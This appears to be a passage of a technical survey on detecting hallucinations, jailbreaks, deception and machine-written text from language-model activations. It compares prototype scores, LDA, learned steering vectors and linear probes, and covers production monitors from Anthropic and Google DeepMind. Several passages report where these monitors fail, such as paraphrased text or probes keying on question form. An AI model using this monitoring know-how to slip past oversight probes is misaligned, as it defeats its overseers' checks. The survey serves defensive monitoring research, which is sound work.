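To see how much the adjustment can matter, suppose the mean difference is (2, 1) and the two coordinates vary independently within each Gaussian class, with variances of 9 and 0.25. A detector that scores along the mean difference uses the weights (2, 1), so the mean scores of the two classes differ by 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. Within each class, the score has a variance of 2²·9 + 1²·0.25 = 36.25 and a standard deviation of 6.02, so the means are 0.83 standard deviations apart. For Gaussian scores with a gap of d standard deviations, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Here the AUROC is about 0.72.

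LDA divides the mean difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance, which gives the weights (2/9, 1/0.25) = (0.22, 4). The means are now 2.11 standard deviations apart, and AUROC rises to 0.93. The second coordinate alone would reach 0.92. The mean difference gives the first coordinate twice as much weight as the second, because the means are further apart there, even though the classes overlap heavily.

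Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a similar pattern in real activations. They classified factual and hallucinated responses with three models of seven to eight billion parameters on three datasets, and report these average AUROCs:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| LDA with a shrunk covariance | 0.920 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |

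The covariance adjustment closes about three quarters of the gap between the mean difference and a trained probe. Statistical tests confirmed that the classes are not Gaussian in all nine combinations of model and dataset, which may explain the rest of the gap.

The title of that paper refers partly to another experiment, in which removing the component along the mean difference lowered AUROC to 0.499. This result is nearly inevitable for a linear classifier, because the two classes then have the same mean in every direction, which leaves the classifier almost nothing to use. The table shows that the mean difference is not the best direction for scoring, and this experiment doesn't contradict that.

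### Why the covariance needs shrinkage

LDA is difficult to use because C is hard to estimate. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Two examples of a class differ from their mean along only one line, and each further example adds at most one new direction, so a thousand examples of each class cover at most 999 + 999 = 1,998 directions. In the other directions, of which there are at least 2,098, the estimated variance is zero. Inverting the matrix would mean dividing by these zeros, so the inverse does not exist. The activations probably vary in those directions too, but the sample is too small to show it.

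Having more examples than dimensions makes inversion possible but not reliable. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are 8,192 examples, twice the number of dimensions. Random matrix theory then predicts that the estimated variances along the principal components will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Dividing by 0.09 gives a direction nearly twelve times the weight it should have, only because the sample happened to vary little along it.

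Shrinkage repairs the estimate by mixing it with a covariance that is the same in all directions:

C′ = (1 − γ)·C + γ·v·I

Here v is the average estimated variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A direction with an estimated variance of zero now has variance γv, so the matrix is invertible. The adjustment also lowers variances that were overestimated by chance and raises those that were underestimated. At γ = 1, the weights point along the mean difference, so γ interpolates between LDA and the mean difference, a range that also matters for steering.

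The developer can choose γ by cross-validation or with the Ledoit-Wolf method, a formula that estimates a good value from the data. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* uses Ledoit-Wolf for datasets with few examples, after a neural network has compressed each activation to 256 numbers.

Too much shrinkage discards useful information. In the example with variances of 9 and 0.25, v is 4.625, and shrinking the true covariance lowers AUROC from 0.93 to 0.91 at γ = 0.1 and to 0.78 at γ = 0.5. When C is known exactly, shrinkage can only hurt, but with real activations the errors in C are large enough to make substantial shrinkage worthwhile. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, and the best values of γ in their main experiments were between roughly 0.25 and 0.75.

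Dividing by small variances may also reduce a probe's performance. When Lee, Seo and Lim rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction before fitting the logistic regression, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, which they attribute to amplified noise in low-variance directions.

An older fix, which *Igeood* (2022) describes for image classifiers, replaces the inverse with a pseudo-inverse. This inverts the non-zero variances and gives no weight to directions in which the training examples did not vary within their classes. Very slight shrinkage has the opposite effect. Sadeghi and Becker show that as γ approaches zero, the weights converge to the part of the mean difference that lies in those directions. All training examples of a class then have the same score, so the detector separates the training set perfectly, but this is a poor guide to how it will perform on new examples.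 Moderate shrinkage uses both this part of the mean difference and the part that the pseudo-inverse keeps.

### Several prototypes per class

With one normal prototype and several undesired ones, the squared-distance score is

s(x) = ‖x − n‖² − minⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

Subtracting the smallest distance is the same as taking the largest difference, so this score is the maximum of several linear probes, one for each undesired prototype. In the earlier example with n = (1, 3), u₁ = (5, 3) and u₂ = (−5, 3), the two probes are 8x₁ − 24 and −12x₁ − 24, where x₁ is the first coordinate. The detector flags activations with x₁ above 3 or below −2, which no single linear probe can do.

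A developer can get the same kind of boundary by training one probe for each known type of deviation and using the highest score. So if a multi-prototype detector outperforms a single linear probe, the advantage may come from having several boundaries. A set of trained probes would be the fairer comparison.

Normal behaviour can also have several prototypes. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compares different numbers of clusters using Mahalanobis distance and reports the best results with eight benign clusters and one malicious cluster. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.922, compared with 0.912 for one cluster per dataset. The comparison used the test data and AUROC hardly changed, so it is weak evidence for any particular number of clusters.

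### A separate covariance for each class

If the normal class has covariance Cₙ and the undesired class has Cᵤ, the terms in which x multiplies itself no longer cancel. For Gaussian classes, the best score is

s(x) = D²ₙ(x) − D²ᵤ(x) + ln|Cₙ| − ln|Cᵤ|

where D²ₙ and D²ᵤ are the squared Mahalanobis distances to n and u, each with its own covariance, and |C| is the determinant, which equals the product of the variances along the principal components. The boundary can now be curved, for instance an ellipse around the normal class.

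The quadratic score can separate classes that have the same mean. Suppose activations have a single coordinate and both classes have mean 0, but the normal class has variance 1 and the undesired class has variance 100. A linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, because it can only flag everything on one side of its threshold, and the undesired activations lie equally often on both sides of zero. The quadratic score flags everything more than about 2.2 units from zero in either direction.

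The two logarithms correct for a bias toward widely spread classes, which are close to most activations when distance is measured in units of the class's own spread. An activation at 1 has a squared distance of 1 from the normal class and only 0.01 from the undesired one, although the normal class is six times as likely to produce it. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* fits a separate covariance to each dataset but omits the logarithms and uses unsquared distances. In general, the resulting score does not rise and fall with the likelihood ratio, although the paper argues that it does. A tuned threshold would make up for the missing logarithms if the distances were squared and each class had one cluster, but not if a class had several, because each cluster has its own determinant. The omission may matter little in practice,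 since the detector reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on activations from LLaVA, a model that takes text and images as input.

Separate covariances also need more data. Undesired examples are usually scarcer, and Cᵤ must be estimated from them alone, so it needs more shrinkage than a shared matrix would.

### Distance to the k-th nearest example

Another option is to drop the prototypes and compare an activation with the stored examples themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) divides each vector by its length and measures the distance from a new vector to its k-th nearest training example. A large distance means that the input is unlike the training data. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the clusters. The contrastive version in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* subtracts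 one such distance from another:

s(x) = rₙ(x) − rᵤ(x)

where rₙ and rᵤ are the distances to the k-th nearest normal and undesired examples. The boundary can bend wherever the data require it.

A small k lets a few mislabelled examples decide the outcome, but a large k can hide small clusters. For example, if a new attack has only 30 examples and k is 50, the 50th nearest undesired example must come from another attack, however close the 30 are. The paper used k = 50 and found little change at higher values, up to 100.

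The method also needs more memory and compute than a linear probe. With 2,000 stored activations of 4,096 numbers each, a straightforward search takes about 8.2 million multiplications per token, while the probe takes 4,096.

### A limit on absolute distance

All the contrastive scores above compare two classes, so they can rate an activation as normal even when it is far from both. Suppose the normal prototype is (1, 0) and the undesired one is (−1, 0), with equally round clusters around them. An activation at (1, 10) is 10 units from the normal prototype and 10.2 from the undesired one. Its squared-distance score is 100 − 104 = −4, the same as the normal prototype's. The softmax over squared distances gives a 98% probability of desired behaviour, and the cosine version at a temperature of 0.1 gives 88%. LDA also gives the activation the same score as the normal prototype, because for round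 clusters its weights point along the mean difference.

Moving the activation to (10, 10) makes the squared-distance score −40, so the detector becomes more confident as the activation moves further from everything in the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, warned that the class probabilities of image classifiers have this weakness. Their remedy was to score an input by its distance to the nearest class mean:

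s(x) = min(D²(x, n), D²(x, u))

The detector flags an activation when this score exceeds a limit. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to prompts to find new kinds of jailbreak.

Even with a shared covariance, this score is not a linear probe, because the minimum distance still contains the quadratic term x·C⁻¹x. This term makes the score large at (1, 10). It is the same for every class, so it cancels when one distance is subtracted from another to find the nearest class. *ALIEN* (Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as very close to a linear layer followed by a soft minimum, which is a fair description of how it picks the nearest class but not of the score's value.

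The term also makes the score slower to compute. Zabolotnyi and colleagues measured 7.5 seconds for a batch of LLaMA-2-7B activations, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for a linear probe, though a more efficient implementation could probably narrow the gap. LDA avoids this delay because the developer can compute its weights once in advance.

In 4,096 dimensions, even typical members of a Gaussian class have a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 4,096 from the class mean, with a standard deviation of about 91. Choosing the limit requires held-out normal examples, because the mean and covariance were estimated from the training examples. Training examples therefore tend to have smaller distances than new ones, and a limit based on them would cause too many false alarms.

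A two-class detector and a threshold on distance may also depend on different directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first nine of the 512 principal components of its final vectors were enough to classify the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave 20.5%. But those 503 were better for recognising pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94 with them and 0.88 with the first nine.

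If language models behave similarly, unfamiliar activations will often stand out in directions where normal ones hardly vary. Shrinkage reduces the weight of those directions, so the value of γ that best separates two known classes may be too high for a distance threshold. A developer who uses both scores should tune γ separately for each.

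## Training the activations to form clusters

Every score so far uses the language model's activations unchanged. If the two classes overlap there, a better distance measure may not help much, but a developer can try to change the activations. Snell and colleagues trained an entire neural network to place images of the same class close together. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) train only a single vector of about 4,000 numbers, called the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV). They add it at a lower-middle layer, and the activations in the final layer then form two clusters, one for truthful answers and one for hallucinations (plausible but false answers).

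### One vector and two prototypes

TSV works on finished answers. The detector runs the question and the answer through the model again and adds the vector v, multiplied by a strength of 5, to the activation of every token at one layer (layer 9 of 32 for LLaMA-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA). The layers above then process the altered activations as usual. From the final layer, the detector takes the last token's activation, divides it by its length to get r, and compares r with a truthful prototype n and a hallucinated prototype u, which also have length 1:

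p(truthful) = sigmoid(10·[r·n − r·u])

This is the cosine softmax from FASB, with the same temperature of 0.1. Dividing by the length probably loses little, because lengths in the final layer hardly vary (around 140 in LLaMA and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B). The vector cannot damage the answer because the answer is already written.

Training starts with random prototypes and a random v. In each round, it computes p for the labelled answers and adjusts v by gradient descent to make the correct labels more probable, without changing the model's own weights. It then moves each prototype slightly towards r̄, the current mean of its class:

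n ← 0.99·n + 0.01·r̄, rescaled to length 1

A moving average makes sense here because every change to v also changes the activations, so a prototype computed once would soon be out of date.

However, this average moves very slowly. The 32 labelled answers fit in one batch of 128, so each round makes one update, and the first stage has 20 rounds. Ignoring the rescaling, the random starting vector still has a weight of 0.99²⁰, or 82%, at the end of this stage. The prototypes are therefore closer to arbitrary targets than to class means, and training is mostly a search for a v that sends truthful answers towards one target and hallucinations towards the other.

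This matters for one of the ablations (experiments that remove part of a method). Without the vector, the prototypes had an AUROC of only 0.52 on TruthfulQA and at most 0.57 on three other datasets. Park and colleagues conclude that reshaping the activations is critical. But prototypes that are mostly random would score close to 0.5 even if the true class means separated the answers well, so the ablation is weak evidence about how well ordinary prototypes work.

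### How one shift can separate two classes

The gain must come from the non-linear layers between the added vector and the final comparison with two prototypes. These layers can make the same shift affect the two classes differently. Adding the same vector to every activation does not separate the classes by itself, because it moves both by the same amount. The final comparison has a flat boundary at a probability of 0.5, as a linear probe does.

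Suppose a later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and its input is −3 for a truthful answer and −1 for a hallucination. The layer outputs 0 for both. If the detector first adds 2, the inputs become −1 and 1, and the layer outputs 0 and 1.

In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) measured such an effect in a similar detector for machine-written text. They projected the change in the final activation onto the difference between the two prototypes. The same vector moved human-written text by an average of 1.67 towards the human side and machine-written text by 0.39 towards the machine side.

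In the example with −3 and −1, a linear probe at the earlier layer could have separated the two answers without any shift. But the later layers can compute nonlinear functions, so a learned shift might separate classes that a linear probe cannot. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing the shift with linear probes on the same data.

### Provisional labels for unlabelled answers

A deployed model produces many unlabelled answers. In its second stage, TSV assigns provisional labels to such answers, keeps the 128 with the most confident labels, and trains for another 20 rounds on these and the original labelled examples.

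The labels come from optimal transport, a method for assigning items to destinations of fixed capacity with the lowest total penalty. Here the items are the unlabelled answers and the destinations are the two classes. The penalty for assigning an answer to a class is higher when the detector gives that class a lower probability. The capacities match the class shares among the labelled examples, so if 40% of those are hallucinations, 40% of the provisional labels will mark hallucinations. A further term allows the method to divide an answer between the classes.

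With only two classes, the solution is simple. If p is now the detector's probability that an answer is a hallucination, the provisional label is

q = sigmoid(20·ln[p/(1 − p)] + b)

where b is the same for every answer and makes the average of q equal to the assumed share. The factor of 20 pushes most labels close to 0 or 1. In effect, the method ranks the answers by p and labels the top share as hallucinations.

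For example, four answers might have p = 0.40, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.55. If the assumed share of hallucinations is 50%, the third answer (p = 0.48) gets q = 0.77 and counts mostly as a hallucination. If the assumed share is 25%, it gets q = 0.05. Assuming the wrong share therefore mislabels the answers near the cut-off.

The confidence filter removes many of these errors. It computes the cross-entropy between q and p, which is low when the detector already assigned a high probability to the provisional label. The third answer has the highest cross-entropy of the four under either share, so the filter drops it first. On TruthfulQA, about 95% of the 128 labels that passed the filter were correct.

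Park and colleagues tested the effect of wrong class shares on TruthfulQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Assuming equal shares lowered AUROC from 0.842 to 0.832 on TruthfulQA and from 0.858 to 0.840 on SciQ. Choosing labelled examples with the true class shares reversed lowered it to 0.821 and 0.827. The first stage alone reached 0.809 and 0.820, so reversing the shares removed most of the second stage's gain. Wrong labels had a similar effect, with AUROC on TruthfulQA falling to 0.813 when a quarter of the provisional labels were wrong.

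These tests don't cover rare deviations. The method assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of the model's answers. Even if they are, the share of deviations estimated from 32 examples can be off by about 9 percentage points. If only 1% of outputs deviate, a random sample of 32 has a 72% chance of containing no deviations. The developer would have to search for deviations, and their share among the labelled examples would no longer match their share in the traffic. If the method then assumed a share of 50%, it would label about half of the unlabelled outputs as deviating, nearly all of them wrongly, and it is unclear whether the confidence filter could handle that many errors. The developer would need a separate estimate of the share.

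### Results and the missing linear probe

The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3.1-8B on four question-answering datasets. TSV used 32 labelled examples for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the others.

| Detector | Training labels | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | none | 0.664 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.626 |
| HaloScope | none | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA | all | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
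| TSV, first stage only | 32 or 64 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| TSV | 32 or 64 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| TSV, fully labelled | all | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

On TruthfulQA, training with 32 labelled answers gave an AUROC of 0.842, almost as good as the 0.855 from labelling all of the roughly 510 training answers. The test set has only about 200 questions, so each AUROC is uncertain by around 0.03, and the difference between the two is small by comparison. Park and colleagues also used 100 labelled validation examples, not counted in the 32, to choose the layer and other settings. Performance was noticeably worse with eight training examples.

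The vector also transferred fairly well. When trained on TruthfulQA, it had an AUROC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, against 0.840 for a vector trained on TriviaQA itself. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so this tests transfer to new questions more than to a new kind of deviation. The choice of judge made a bigger difference. The labels in the table depend on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, TSV's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.751 for LLaMA, though it stayed at 0.872 for Qwen.

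None of the eleven baselines is a linear probe trained on labelled examples. The closest is CCS, which fits a linear classifier without labels by requiring consistent probabilities for a statement and its negation. HaloScope uses a subspace of the activations to estimate labels for unlabelled answers, then trains a classifier on them. SAPLMA uses labels, but it is a neural network with three hidden layers, applied to the unshifted activations. Its first hidden layer alone has about a million weights, which is a lot for 510 examples. The obvious missing baseline is a regularised logistic regression on a middle layer, trained on the same 32 answers.

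Other studies suggest that such a probe could be a strong competitor, at least with more labels. Lee, Seo and Lim compared the official TSV code with linear probes on TruthfulQA. TSV had an AUROC of 0.812, while logistic regression had 0.940 at the best layer and 0.895 at the last one. Park and colleagues saw overlap in a two-dimensional plot of the final layer, but this is compatible with good linear separation in the full space. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found AUROCs of 0.904 or higher on four benchmarks for linear probes on a single middle layer. Neural network probes rarely improved on them by more than 0.01, so there was little non-linear structure left to exploit.

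The comparison by Lee, Seo and Lim puts TSV at a disadvantage, though. Their probes had thousands of labels, and the answers came from the datasets, whereas TSV was designed for answers from the model being tested. In a small pilot, the mean difference computed from dataset answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on a model's own answers, so a high score in one setting may not predict a high score in the other. They also found that with 200 labels or fewer, a classifier restricted to three directions outperformed full logistic regression. With 32 labels, an ordinary probe might score much lower than 0.940.

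Some high scores in this field may not depend on the activations. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares detectors with a classifier that uses only an embedding of the text. This classifier outperformed one of the activation-based detectors on two benchmarks, HaluEval and MedHallu.

Differences in set-up also make it hard to combine results from separate papers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors, not including TSV, on models' own answers under a single protocol. For Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA averaged 0.81 on question answering and HaloScope 0.61, a gap of 20 points, compared with only 4 points in the table above. The datasets differ, but the smaller gap in the table may mean that SAPLMA was an unusually weak baseline in the TSV experiments.

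### The cost of a second pass

Unlike a linear probe, TSV has to recompute every layer above the one where it adds the vector. With the vector at layer 9 of 32, it recomputes 23 layers, which takes about 5 billion multiplications per token. TSV cannot reuse the intermediate results from generation because it shifts the activations of all tokens, including those of the question.

This takes little compute when the answer is already finished, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one by one. Methods that sample ten answers to check their consistency need far more compute. Park and colleagues report that training and testing together took about 0.1 GPU-hours. Their vector also did slightly better than LoRA, a common finetuning method, which trained about 800 times as many parameters within the same framework.

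Scoring each token during generation would add about 70% to the compute per token, because the developer would have to run a shifted copy of the upper layers alongside the normal ones. TSV has been tested only on short, complete answers, so its accuracy on unfinished ones is unknown. For now, it is better suited to checking an answer before the user sees it than to correcting one as the model writes.

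### Recognising machine-written text

Steer-to-Detect applies the same idea to telling machine-written text from human writing. A language model, by default Llama 3.1 8B, reads a text it did not write. The method adds a learned vector at layer 11, averages the activations over the last quarter of the tokens and the last eight layers, and scores the result along the difference between two prototypes. The prototypes move faster than in TSV, with a decay rate of 0.9 and many more updates, so they do end up close to the class means.

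Liang and Li trained their detector, Steer-to-Detect, on 512 pairs of human and machine texts. When trained on ChatGPT text, it detected all of the ChatGPT text in the test set at a 1% false positive rate, along with 92% of the text from Google's PaLM and 83% of the text from Claude Instant. RepreGuard, which uses activations without shifting them, detected 81% of the PaLM text and 79% of the Claude Instant text. On a benchmark with newer models, Steer-to-Detect trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash text detected 61% of the text from GPT-5.4, while the next best detector found 36%.

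This study includes the comparison that the TSV experiments lack. Liang and Li trained logistic regression, another linear classifier and a small neural network on the same activations without the shift. The test texts were human documents that AI models had partly or fully revised. These are the AUROCs on revisions by models not used in training:

| Sentences revised | Logistic regression | Neural network | Steer-to-Detect |
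|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| About 75% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| All | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The learned shift improved AUROC over logistic regression by at most 3 points. Some of this gain may come from Steer-to-Detect's different final classifier, as Liang and Li acknowledge. So with 512 training pairs, most of the relevant information was available to a linear probe. The advantage could be larger with very few labels, but Liang and Li did not run the probes on smaller training sets.

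The threshold is set using only human-written text, so that 1% of a calibration sample scores above it. On new text, the false positive rate was between 0.8% and 1.3%. The proven bound on the error is loose. With 1,000 calibration texts and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the true rate is within 4.4 percentage points of the target.

Two results suggest caution about using the technique elsewhere. When another model had polished the machine-written text, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97% to 24%. Performance also depended heavily on the model used to process the text. Average AUROC was above 0.99 with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and even the small OPT-2.7B, but only 0.77 with Gemma 2 9B and 0.69 with Mistral 7B. Liang and Li recommend trying several models on held-out data and picking the best. A developer who wants to read the activations of one particular model does not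 have that choice, so should check early whether a learned shift works for it.

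## Fitting a linear probe and testing what it has learned

Most linear probes are logistic regressions. Their score has the same form as the squared-distance prototype score, s(x) = w·x + b, but an optimiser fits the weights to predict the labels of the training examples. This often makes a probe more accurate than class means on new data that resembles the training set. On other data the advantage can disappear, and the choice of training examples then matters more than the fitting method.

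### Logistic loss and regularisation

Let p = sigmoid(s(x)) be the estimated probability of deviation. The logistic loss of an example is −ln p if it deviates and −ln(1 − p) if it is normal. A deviating example with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with p = 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The optimiser minimises the total loss plus a penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation:

Σ loss + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

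where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps. In each step, a deviating example adds a multiple of its x to the weights, in proportion to 1 − p, and a normal example subtracts a multiple of its x, in proportion to p. Examples that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have little influence. The weights depend mainly on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, whereas a class mean depends equally on every example in the class.

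A very strong penalty removes this difference by keeping the weights so small that p is nearly the same for every example. All examples in a class then influence the weights about equally, and the weights point along the difference between the class means. So λ moves the probe between a freely fitted classifier and a prototype detector, much as γ does for LDA.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, fitted probes at several evenly spaced layers of a ChatGPT model and got the best results with a setting equivalent to λ = 1,000. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used λ = 10 after rescaling every coordinate to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The two values are not comparable. If all activations were ten times as large, weights a tenth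 of the size would give the same scores and incur a hundredth of the penalty. The total loss, unlike the penalty, also grows with the number of examples. Choosing λ by cross-validation is safer than copying a published value, and the layer can be chosen the same way.

### What training adds to averaging, and what it risks

In the earlier chemistry example, where harmful behaviour added 1 to the first coordinate and chemistry added 5 to the second, the mean difference was (1, 4), which points mostly along the topic coordinate. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) and b = −0.5 classifies every example correctly, and logistic regression with a moderate penalty moves towards it. Harmless chemistry questions and harmful requests on other topics have high losses under the mean difference, and those losses push the topic weight down. In general, training gives less weight to directions in which a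 class varies widely. LDA does the same, but logistic regression doesn't need to estimate a covariance matrix.

Training cannot remove the topic from the probe if all the harmful examples are about chemistry and none of the harmless ones are. The data then consist of two points, (0, 0) and (1, 5), and many weight vectors separate them. The L2 penalty selects the direction (1, 5), which is again the mean difference, so training fails in the same way as averaging, whatever the value of λ.

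Real activations leave far more room for such ambiguity because, as with LDA, there are fewer examples than coordinates. The weights can then change in many directions without affecting any training score. The probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are randomly shuffled, so a perfect fit is not evidence of a good direction. Once a probe separates the classes, doubling its weights always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum without a penalty.

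Neither logistic regression nor the mean difference is consistently better when both are tested on the same data. Bajwa and Poesio tested them on Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations, but the mean difference was better at detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They attribute the difference partly to the data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports small gaps between the methods on most styles of medical writing. On clinical notes in telegraphic shorthand, the style furthest from the textbook prose used for training, the mean difference was better in all four models, by 0.07 AUROC on average. The paper suggests that logistic regression had fit the textbook prose too closely. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness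 Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared the mean difference, LDA and logistic regression on several kinds of true and false statements, and chose logistic regression for its performance across kinds.

Training can also produce a curved boundary. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) started from a fitted linear probe and added terms that multiply coordinates. In some models, this raised accuracy on particular categories of harmful prompts by up to 10%. The gains were smaller elsewhere, so a linear probe remains a sensible first choice.

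### From token scores to a score for the conversation

A conversation can have thousands of tokens but usually has only one label. The simplest way to get one score per conversation is to average the token scores. For both the linear probe and the squared-distance prototype score, this average equals the score of the average activation.

The developer also has to decide which tokens to include. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio used pairs of texts that have the same unfinished factual statement but different system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model), one for an honest assistant and one for a deceptive assistant. They took activations only from the statement's tokens, because the system prompt contains the label as a word. In their high-stakes data, they also excluded formatting tokens that were identical in both classes, which made up 53% of each training text. A prototype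 detector needs the same precautions, since it would otherwise average the label or the formatting into its prototypes.

### Anthropic's probe for text as it is written

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that computes a score after every token. The probe reads the activations of all layers, joined into one long vector. In the paper's example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, computing the score takes about 377,000 multiplications and additions per token, which is negligible compared with running a second language model.

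Each training label applies to a whole exchange, which causes a problem when an exchange becomes harmful only partway through. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless beginning, but only one of them turns harmful. An ordinary logistic loss pushes the probe towards p = 0.5 throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not cause an alarm. They also gave each position t a weight in the loss that rises steeply with its smoothed score zₜ:

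aₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a harmful exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 4. With equal weights, the average loss is 2.04. Nearly all of it comes from the first two positions, so the optimiser raises their scores. The new weights are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, which reduce the loss to 0.02, so the early scores can stay low. If the exchange is harmless, the new weights increase the loss from 1.37 to 4.01, because the high final score is a false alarm. The new weights therefore suit a system in which one alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

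The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Each change alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together reduced it most. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The best probe almost matched a classifier finetuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

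The experiments did not include class means, but harmless tokens in harmful exchanges would probably make them less reliable. If 90% of the tokens in those exchanges are harmless, the undesired prototype is u = 0.9n + 0.1h, where n is the mean of the harmless tokens and h is the mean of the truly harmful ones. The mean difference, u − n = 0.1(h − n), points in the right direction but is only a tenth as long as it would be with accurate token labels, while the random error in the means is about as large. The boundary halfway between n and u is also far too close to n. A developer could avoid this by marking the harmful passages, but that takes more labelling.

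In the full system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of queries. About 1,700 hours of attempted attacks uncovered one serious vulnerability. The added compute was 3.5% of what the previous generation of classifiers required. These results are for both stages together, so they don't show how well the probe would protect a model on its own.

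### Google DeepMind's probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues wanted probes for Gemini that they could train on short prompts and use on prompts of up to a million tokens. Their baseline, a linear probe that averages its scores across tokens, missed 14% of short cyberattack requests and 99% of long ones. It failed on long prompts because averaging dilutes the scores of a few harmful tokens. For example, if 500 harmful tokens score 10 and 899,500 tokens of ordinary code score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

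Using the highest score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a long text has more chances to contain a misleading token. The second probe in the table keeps a running average in which each new token has a weight of one half, and then takes the highest value. The attention probes are not linear, because they pass each activation through a small neural network and then learn how much weight to give each token. The windowed version computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

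| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Attention, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

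The weighted error covers all the test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Training on long prompts gave the lowest error of the five but took 22 times the computing resources, so Kramár and colleagues preferred the windowed design. They also trained every probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best on validation data. This typically lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than a better design did.

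Like Google DeepMind's second probe, Anthropic's linear probe responds to short passages, but it apparently raises fewer false alarms. One possible reason is that its training used smoothed scores and penalised the highest ones, whereas Google DeepMind's probe learned to predict from the average over the whole prompt and only later switched to the highest running average. The tasks and data differ too much to be sure that this is the reason.

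A prototype detector that averages activations has the same problem, and a developer can fix it the same way, by computing a prototype score for each token and taking the highest windowed average.

### Evidence that probes learn surface patterns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, taking each class from a different dataset. Most of the probes were support vector machines, which are similar to logistic regression. Accuracy was always above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets, but the probes detected only between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two datasets they had not been trained on, HarmBench and AdvBench.

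The low recall doesn't seem to be due only to a badly placed threshold, which could cause it even if the direction were good. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 16.5% of HarmBench and 21.7% of AdvBench, but also 20.8% of Dolly, an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts, so at that threshold it did no better than chance. The malicious training prompts were mostly questions, while the harmless training prompts were mostly instructions, as are most prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes may largely have separated questions from instructions.

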